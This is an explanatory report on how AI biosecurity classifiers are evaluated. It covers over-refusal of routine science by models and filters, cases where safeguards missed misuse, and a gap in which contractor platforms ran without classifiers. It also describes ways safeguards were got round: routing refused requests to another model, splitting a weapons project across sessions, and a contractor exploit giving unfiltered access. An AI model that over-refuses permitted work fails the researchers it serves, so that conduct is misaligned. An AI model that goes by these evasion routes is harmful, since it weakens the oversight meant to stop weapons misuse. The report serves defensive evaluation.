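Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which concealed a hazard. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. In most configurations, the filters caused more refusals than the models did. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

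The excess of routine refusals grew with the biosafety level, a rating of the laboratory precautions that the work requires, from BSL-1 (organisms that rarely make healthy people ill) to BSL-3 (pathogens that can cause serious disease through the air). Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens therefore seem to face the largest excess, perhaps because the pathogens' names trigger the filters. The benchmark has too few tasks at BSL-4, the highest level, to show whether the pattern continues there.

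Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. That is what one would expect if the systems differed mainly in how strict they were and hardly at all in their ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. (The 16 configurations aren't independent, since several share a provider and probably a filter.)

The benchmark's design accounts for some of this result, because its developers filled the routine tasks with words that might trigger a filter and kept obvious ones out of the red-team tasks. A filter that reads only the prompt will also almost never find a hazard in an attached file. Wintermute and colleagues don't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, and a developer that chooses to block dual-use virology would count many of those refusals as correct. The benchmark is good evidence that filters respond to the wording of a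 request, but its rates don't measure how often filters err on ordinary scientific traffic.

Wintermute and colleagues hope that letting models reason about the biology will help. They tested this by asking the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%, a gain of three tasks at most. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20% in one configuration, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. On these numbers, asking the model to look for danger made it more likely to refuse both red-team and routine tasks. The researchers call their estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests.

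One refusal can ruin a long task for an agent. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, only 36% of tasks would finish.

Wrong blocks can also disrupt urgent work. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was presumably the cruise ship outbreak in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that three people died and about two dozen Americans had been on board.

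The published account leaves out how many requests failed, how long the problem lasted and whether a classifier or the model's own training caused it. Although this is only one anecdote, it is consistent with the effect of base rates on precision. During an outbreak, many more people have legitimate reasons to ask detailed questions about one pathogen, so a smaller share of the requests a classifier flags on that subject are harmful, at a time when delays do the most damage. A developer could prepare by setting up verified access for public-health agencies before an emergency.

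According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's leaders were also reluctant to have ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on it. Hundreds of users reportedly began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges.

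### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account so far of what the company's biological classifiers stopped and let through. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

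| Research | What the classifier did | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the chikungunya virus | Blocked all the related exchanges Anthropic first reviewed | Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to weaker models, according to Anthropic | Two weaker models helped for several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Didn't block it | Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour |
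| Designing venom-based molecules | Blocked little | The researcher built a design pipeline |
| Redesigning toxins | Blocked little | Claude helped with the research and progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate despite the block.

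It found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so blocking the request on Claude did not necessarily keep the answer from the researcher. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but the operator regained access within days.

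The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had less stringent safeguards because Anthropic considered them much less capable. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It sees the case as evidence that its stronger safeguards force people onto weaker models, which help them much less. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts were blocked on the stronger models, and it judged the amount of help itself.

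Opus 5 did far more for the poxvirus researcher, drafting the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifier allowed this because the application focused on weakening the virus. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade the immune system, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the classifier should have blocked this.

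The two toxin cases are clearer. Anthropic designed that classifier to keep novices from making *known* weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these researchers were working on new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons, so the classifier worked as designed. Testing with more attackers or better disguises wouldn't have revealed this problem, because nobody needed a jailbreak.

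In three of the five cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through and Anthropic later banned accounts, so news headlines about Anthropic "blocking" these efforts can mislead. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution.

These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and knows only about activity it found. In a separate search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

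Intermediaries made enforcement harder. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages within days. A reviewer can't infer one user's intentions from such a mixed history. The chikungunya platform used a service that didn't retain its data, so Anthropic had less to review. Banning an intermediary cuts off many customers, including those doing ordinary science, but the operator can open new accounts.

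### Robustness and coverage

These cases involve two properties of a safeguard, robustness and coverage. Robustness is how well a classifier recognises the content it is supposed to catch when someone tries to disguise it. Coverage is how much of the relevant activity the classifier screens. Bounties measure robustness, because every participant's messages go through the classifier and every target question is within its scope.

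If a classifier screens a share *C* of harmful exchanges and has recall *R* on those, then

share of all harmful exchanges caught = *C* × *R*.

With 95% recall and 80% coverage, the safeguard catches 76% of harmful exchanges. Increasing recall to 99% only raises this to about 79%, and even perfect recall would miss a fifth of them. The actual share caught may be lower if people who want to cause harm seek out whatever the classifier doesn't cover.

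In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this in its August risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap had existed since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. Over those eleven months, about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

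The cause was a setting meant for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable actors that Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message the contractors had sent, and it rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

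That result is only partly reassuring, because the search depended on another classifier and The Next Web's account mentions no check of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had cleared. If Sonnet 5 read only the contractors' messages, it may have missed conversations in which the danger appeared in the model's answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

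A few contractors exploited a flaw in the same platforms to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifiers set to block. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, but not that the company would reveal them all. Other developers may have similar gaps that they haven't found or published. They can look for gaps with fairly little effort by setting the classifier to flag a harmless test message, then sending that message through every product and internal platform. If no flag appears in the logs, the classifier isn't covering that route.

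Coverage also depends on the subject. Anthropic reported in September that it had launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These partly fill the gap in its protection against explosives, but the report gives no error rates for them.

### When a single exchange can't reveal intent

A vaccine researcher and someone in a weapons programme may ask exactly the same question. A classifier that reads only that exchange cannot tell them apart, however much it is improved. Anthropic draws this conclusion from the toxin cases, arguing that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use work. Developers need information from outside the exchange to distinguish the two.

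Account review is one source of further evidence. In the invented traffic above, a flagged exchange has a 1.9% chance of being harmful. Suppose reviewers notice something about the account that is 20 times as common among harmful flagged exchanges as among harmless ones. The odds that the exchange is harmful rise from about 1:52 to about 20:52, a probability of 28%. That would justify having someone read the account's history, though probably not an automatic report to the police.

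This arithmetic can make repeated flags look like stronger evidence than they are, because the flags aren't independent. A virologist whose work triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. Breaking the access rules is also weak evidence that someone is working on weapons. Scientists in unsupported countries may hide their location to use Claude for ordinary research, and most of the work found in Anthropic's 30-day search was ordinary.

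Reviewers can also look at how requests fit together. In one of the report's conventional-weapons cases, a group developing guided rockets divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic identified the project by investigating the accounts.

**Vetted access** checks users before they start a conversation. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic describes as open to life science professionals, offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic had planned something similar from the start, saying in its May 2025 description of its safeguards that it would let some users reach models whose output these classifiers didn't restrict.

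Vetting researchers can reduce wrongful blocks and improve the classifier's precision. If three-quarters of the 4,000 flags on professionals in the earlier example came from people who then joined such a programme, total flags would fall from 5,000 to 2,000. Precision would rise to almost 5%, assuming that none of the 95 harmful exchanges came from the people who joined. The developer could also keep a strict threshold for everyone else with less disruption to scientific work.

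That assumption is weak because credentials don't show what research is ultimately for. Anthropic describes the people in its five cases as working scientists, and at least some had the backing of credible institutions. Checking their credentials would only have confirmed that they were biologists. Some may not have known the ultimate purpose of their research themselves. Anthropic notes that most scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Useful vetting therefore has to consider the institution and the purpose of the work, and it should continue after approval. It may also exclude legitimate researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions, or in countries the developer doesn't serve.

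Exempting verified users deliberately reduces coverage, so it requires records of who is exempt and why. In the contractor gap, tens of thousands of people were exempted unintentionally, and Anthropic kept no log of what the classifiers would have caught.

Monitoring conversations afterward can catch some of what a live classifier misses. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempted and successful jailbreaks. Offline classifiers don't delay responses, so they can use more computing power and review whole conversations. When investigators learn of a new technique, they can search old conversations for it and use any misses to retrain the live classifier.

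Monitoring requires the company to keep data. Some customers choose services that retain nothing, often to protect patients' records or trade secrets, which leaves nothing to review later. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require at least basic data retention, as well as checks on accounts and institutions. Monitoring also happens after the model has answered, so it works better against a long project than against an expert who needs only one answer.

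## Why does testing need dangerous material, and how is it handled?

A developer can send a harmless test message to check that a classifier is switched on. Measuring how often it misses dangerous content is harder, because the tester needs dangerous content to send.

The tester also needs a lot of it. If a guard misses 1% of harmful exchanges, someone who tests it on 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no misses at all. When a guard catches all of *n* independent harmful exchanges, the 95% upper limit on its false negative rate is

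1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit falls to 1% when *n* is about 300. A developer making this claim for each of the five CBRNE domains would need about 1,500 harmful exchanges, and more to cover translated or reworded versions.

Someone also has to confirm that the exchanges are harmful. For weapons content, this means knowing whether an answer is correct and detailed enough to use, so experts have to write reference answers or check the chatbot's. The reference answers can be more dangerous than anything the chatbot wrote, because a chatbot's answer may contain mistakes that a novice can't spot, and experts have removed those mistakes from the reference answers.

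### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of problem a name. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Three of his categories apply directly to classifier tests:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An expert answer key is the clearest example in testing.
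- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. Learning that something is possible may be enough for a skilled person to work out the rest.
- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing people towards information that is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many options to search through, and a list of the questions that worry experts most would shorten the search.

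A chatbot can help an attacker by picking out the relevant public facts and putting them in order, and a published test set can help too. This risk, called an attention hazard, weakens the companies' argument that their chatbots' answers about weapons contained only public information.

Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire by signaling that it is valuable. He also leaves open how common or serious information hazards are compared with the benefits of sharing information. A tester can use his categories to identify what might go wrong, but not to decide whether to publish.

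### Where the material arises

A test of a weapons classifier can produce five kinds of hazardous material.

| Material | Main hazard | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Can reveal which steps experts consider critical | Question writers and the people running the test |
| Model answers | Some may be correct and detailed | The grader, and experts who check a sample |
| Rubrics and answer keys | Contain selected and checked information | The grader and the experts who write them |
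| Successful jailbreaks | Can unlock many answers at once | The developer's safeguards team and testers who check the repair |
| Training data from a model without refusals | Puts many harmful answers in one place | The team that trains the classifier |

Few people involved in testing need access to all of the sensitive material. A red teamer can attack a system without seeing the answer key, and an expert can check an answer without knowing which jailbreak produced it. Much of the material also needs no human reader, because an automated grader can compare answers with a rubric and send only a sample to experts.

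Sharing more with testers can improve a test, though. Anthropic gave participants in its later bounties sample questions with their rubrics, which helped them aim for the kind of answer the company wanted to prevent.

FAR.AI took its rubrics from another model's answers without directly checking their accuracy. Expert corrections would make such rubrics better for recognising dangerous answers, but also more useful to anyone who stole them.

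A successful jailbreak usually contains no weapons information, and it is of little use once the developer has blocked it. Developers can therefore publish old jailbreaks more safely than old answer keys. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Both the training data and the model that generated it need protection. Anyone who could query that model freely could generate new examples instead of stealing the existing ones. Internal access can be much wider than a company intends. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, ran for eleven months without biological classifiers.

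### Questions that avoid the hazard

The simplest way to keep a test from spreading dangerous material is to leave that material out. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapons maker would need. The questions are meant to indicate dangerous knowledge without giving it away.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, both alone and inside an AI agent that could search and use tools. The model answered 74.6% of the questions correctly alone and 78.5% as an agent. Anyone can repeat this test, because the questions and code are public.

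But WMDP measures what a model knows. It can't measure how often a classifier misses harmful content, because a classifier that labels these questions harmless may well be right. A recall test needs items that the classifier should flag.

### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in resembles a dangerous item closely enough that the classifier should flag it, but is safer to handle. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) used stand-ins to test a tool that screens genome-editing plans before anyone carries them out. They tested its classifier for dangerous proteins on 482 stand-in toxins and 362 harmless proteins, none of them a real agent of concern.

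The classifier caught 72% of the stand-in toxins, with a wide 95% interval of 43% to 89%, at a false positive rate of 1.1%. To check whether it could be relying on a shortcut, the researchers tested a much cruder classifier that used only the proportions of amino acids in each protein, not their order in the chain. The cruder classifier caught 56%.

A classifier could therefore achieve much of the performance on this test using only a superficial feature. Ali and colleagues trained a third version to ignore that feature. It still ranked toxins above harmless proteins very well, with an AUROC of 98.5%, but it caught only 54% of the toxins at the same false positive rate, so Ali and colleagues don't claim that the classifier outperforms the superficial feature alone at this threshold.

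The main weakness of stand-ins is that a classifier may rely on a shortcut feature that real agents of concern don't share. It can then do well in the test and badly in use, and testing with more stand-ins of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Ali and colleagues call stand-ins necessary but acknowledge that using them limits how far the results apply to real hazards.

Stand-ins are also easy to produce in bulk, which can make a test look larger than it is. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts an upper limit of 1.0% on its false refusal rate. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of one gene. If each template counts as one independent test, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63%. Ali and colleagues report both limits. The same concern applies to the few hundred synthetic prompts in the nuclear classifier's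 test, because Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples.

A trusted laboratory could check whether harmless stand-ins work by running several classifiers on both the stand-ins and a secured set of real hazards, then publishing each classifier's recall on each set. If the same classifiers did well on both, outsiders would have some reason to trust the stand-ins. If the rankings differed, the stand-ins would be a poor guide to which classifier to deploy. An easy test can hide such differences. For example, BioSafe-Guard's lead over its closest rival became clear only after rewording.

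### Withheld prompts and summary results

Testers who use hazardous prompts can keep them private. In a second experiment, Provatas and colleagues gave two AI agents and three ordinary chatbots requests about possible biological misuse. They published a level for each response, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for help resembling a workable process, but withheld the exact prompts and outputs. They also told the agents' developers about the findings before publication.

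All 20 agent responses reached level 2 or 3, compared with 7 of the 30 chatbot responses. But outsiders can't check whether a level 3 answer was correct or whether another grader would have given it the same level. The paper reports no measure of agreement between graders, and Provatas and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts weren't fully standardised. The paper's WMDP result is much easier to verify but less relevant to safeguards.

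Publishing only summaries can protect the test as well as the public. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, reports overall statistics so that developers can't identify individual tasks and optimise their models for them. It also withholds the solutions to its private tasks from the companies whose models it tests.

SecureBio keeps some tasks as a holdout set, which it shares with nobody outside the organisation. If a model did much better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, those tasks might have leaked or entered its training data. SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that can help it find leaked copies.

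However, a single overall figure doesn't show whether a guard's misses are random or concentrated in one style of prompt. Testers can publish separate rates for broad families of attack and for each weapons domain without printing any prompts. Each rate would need enough test items to be meaningful, so testers would have to collect more hazardous material.

### Vetted people and controlled copies

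Some researchers need to see the test items. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many with original photographs or microscope images. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the data are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology.

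Vetting people reduces the chance that one of them will misuse the data, but every organisation that stores a copy adds another chance of a leak. If 20 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a test set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% in that year and 63% over five years. It is safer for one organisation to keep the data and run the tests for everyone else, as SecureBio does with some of its private tests.

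Deleting the material also makes results harder to check. Ali and colleagues didn't keep the raw responses from some of their tests of language models, so nobody can regrade them under a different rule. Storing the responses securely would let a later reviewer check the grades, but the stored responses would remain a hazard.

### Nuclear secrecy

For nuclear weapons, US law limits who can see the material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition, it covers information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and using that material to produce energy. It excludes information the government has declassified or removed from the category.

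Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* provision, anyone who shares Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only has reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose, the maximum is ten years. Another provision makes it a crime to acquire Restricted Data with the same intent.

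These offences probably don't cover a researcher who assembles a test from public nuclear questions in good faith. The law is much stricter for insiders. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* provision covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees, including those at the national laboratories. They commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if they mean no harm.

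Outside checks of nuclear classifiers are especially hard because the people best qualified to grade the answers can't explain their grades to outsiders. Even marking an answer right or wrong can reveal a secret. If a laboratory marked an outside tester's 100 guesses about a weapon's design, the tester would learn which ones were correct.

Outsiders can test a nuclear classifier for false positives more easily than for false negatives, although a false negative could do more damage. People without a security clearance can recognise physics coursework as harmless, so they could measure how often the classifier blocks it. But measuring how often it misses the most dangerous answers requires someone who knows which answers are correct.

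Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but has to make the decision in writing and can't delegate it. The section titled *Can information generated by private entities* (2018) requires the department to announce the decision publicly, but not necessarily to reveal any details. A chatbot's answer or a test set written at a university would presumably count as privately generated information.

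Much radiological content probably falls outside this definition, because radiological devices can use industrial or medical sources that aren't special nuclear material. Secrecy law therefore doesn't explain why researchers have published so little about radiological classifiers.

US export controls may apply to all of these domains. The Export Administration Regulations cover some technical information as well as equipment, and showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Information freely available to the public is generally exempt, so a team that withholds a test set for safety reasons may lose that exemption and may need legal advice before sharing the set with colleagues from other countries. SecureBio lists export controls among the laws it follows with advice from lawyers, but evaluators publish little about how these rules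 affect particular tests.

### When safeguards block the tester

Outside researchers often test models through the same services as ordinary customers, so a company's safeguards can interfere with the tests. Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could screen proteins as well as their classifier. In an early run, the provider's filter blocked their requests to Claude Opus, so they got no scores for it.

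Claude Opus 4.8 responded in a later run, but it refused to judge 76% of the stand-in toxins and 7% of the harmless proteins. Its results depend almost entirely on how the tester counts those refusals.

| How refusals count | Stand-in toxins caught | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 28% | 1.5% |
| Counted as flags | 83% | 8% |

The 28% figure covers only the minority of toxins that Opus agreed to judge. The 83% figure counts every refusal as a correct detection, although Opus may have refused only because the request looked sensitive. Ali and colleagues report both figures and don't treat the refusals as proof that Opus had screened the proteins.

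Testers can avoid this problem if the developer gives them a version of the model without filters or refusals. SecureBio asks for such versions to measure what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. It also tests versions close to the one customers will use. A researcher without a relationship with the developer is unlikely to get early access to either.

A tester could also lose an account, because repeated prompts about weapons look like misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban accounts over suspected biological misuse, and an automated system may not recognise a safety test. Well-documented cases are hard to find, so it is unclear how often legitimate testers lose accounts this way. Companies could reduce the risk by registering testers in advance and exempting only their testing accounts, while still logging what those accounts do.

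### Deciding what to publish

The most detailed public guidance comes from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. It reflects discussions among the Forum's member companies and sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, testers' expertise, main results, limitations |
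| 2 | Trusted experts, agencies and other developers | Detailed methods, full threat models, detailed analysis |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, and others who need it for a decision | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets |

The tiers aren't fixed. A public report should normally name the models tested, but the Forum makes an exception when naming an unreleased model would expose a serious weakness in it. Testers can share a vulnerability more widely after the developer fixes it or after a set period, such as 12 months. A report that uses a private benchmark should still include one example question, with anything hazardous removed.

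Under this guidance, the main results of a biology bounty would normally be public, including the totals missing from OpenAI's announcements. The UK AI Security Institute published its main results on biological safeguards but kept the models' names and the attacks secret.

One argument for more openness is that it would make developers' results easier to trust. A developer that reports its own classifier's error rate benefits from a low number, and outsiders who see only the result can't find labelling mistakes or tell whether the test was unusually easy. Shared methods also let researchers compare classifiers and avoid repeating one another's work. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want especially high transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The same reasoning applies when a developer releases a capable model because it believes its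 classifier will stop misuse.

The case for restricting publication is that nobody can take back a published answer key or jailbreak. A tester who withholds details can release them later, so waiting usually does less permanent damage than publishing too early. Publishing also helps attackers find weaknesses faster than developers can repair them, at least when the repair is difficult.

Restricting publication can bias the public evidence, however. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers not to publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until the developer has fixed it. This is sensible in each case, but it means successful defences can be published immediately, while failures are published late or never. A reader who averaged the published results would then overestimate how robust the classifiers are. Developers could limit this bias by announcing each test before it starts,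 then publishing at least its size and broad outcome within a fixed time.

### Checks by people who can see the data

An independent evaluator with secure access can partly meet both demands. SecureBio, for example, chooses its own methods and writes its own reports. Developers see these reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio withholds hazardous information, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

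The public still has to trust the evaluator. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests, which creates a conflict of interest. It discloses the funding and refuses any that depends on the results, but these steps only reduce the conflict.

Partial releases can allow some checks without that trust. Ali and colleagues published the classifier's numerical summary of each protein, its correct label, and its catalogue number in a public database, but not the sequences. This is enough to recalculate the classifier's 72% detection rate. They also state whether outsiders can rebuild each main result from public sources, recalculate it from the released files, or reproduce it only with restricted data.

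They also published a cryptographic digest of each file in the release. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file is edited, even slightly. A developer could publish the digest of a secret test set and, years later, let an authorised auditor confirm that the file hadn't changed. The digest wouldn't show that the labels were correct or that the developer had written the test before seeing the results.

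For nuclear weapons, a government laboratory could keep a classified test set and run classifiers from several developers on it. Officials would have to review the results before releasing them, but overall error rates should reveal far less than the questions or individual grades. Even just the number of items and each classifier's two error rates would give outsiders a comparison that no developer can currently provide alone.

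Two evaluators could also write separate private tests for the same classifier without sharing their questions. Similar error rates on both tests would be much better evidence than similar rates from one evaluator repeating its own test. If the results differed, a small group with access to both sets could find out whether the cause was the questions, the grading or the classifier.
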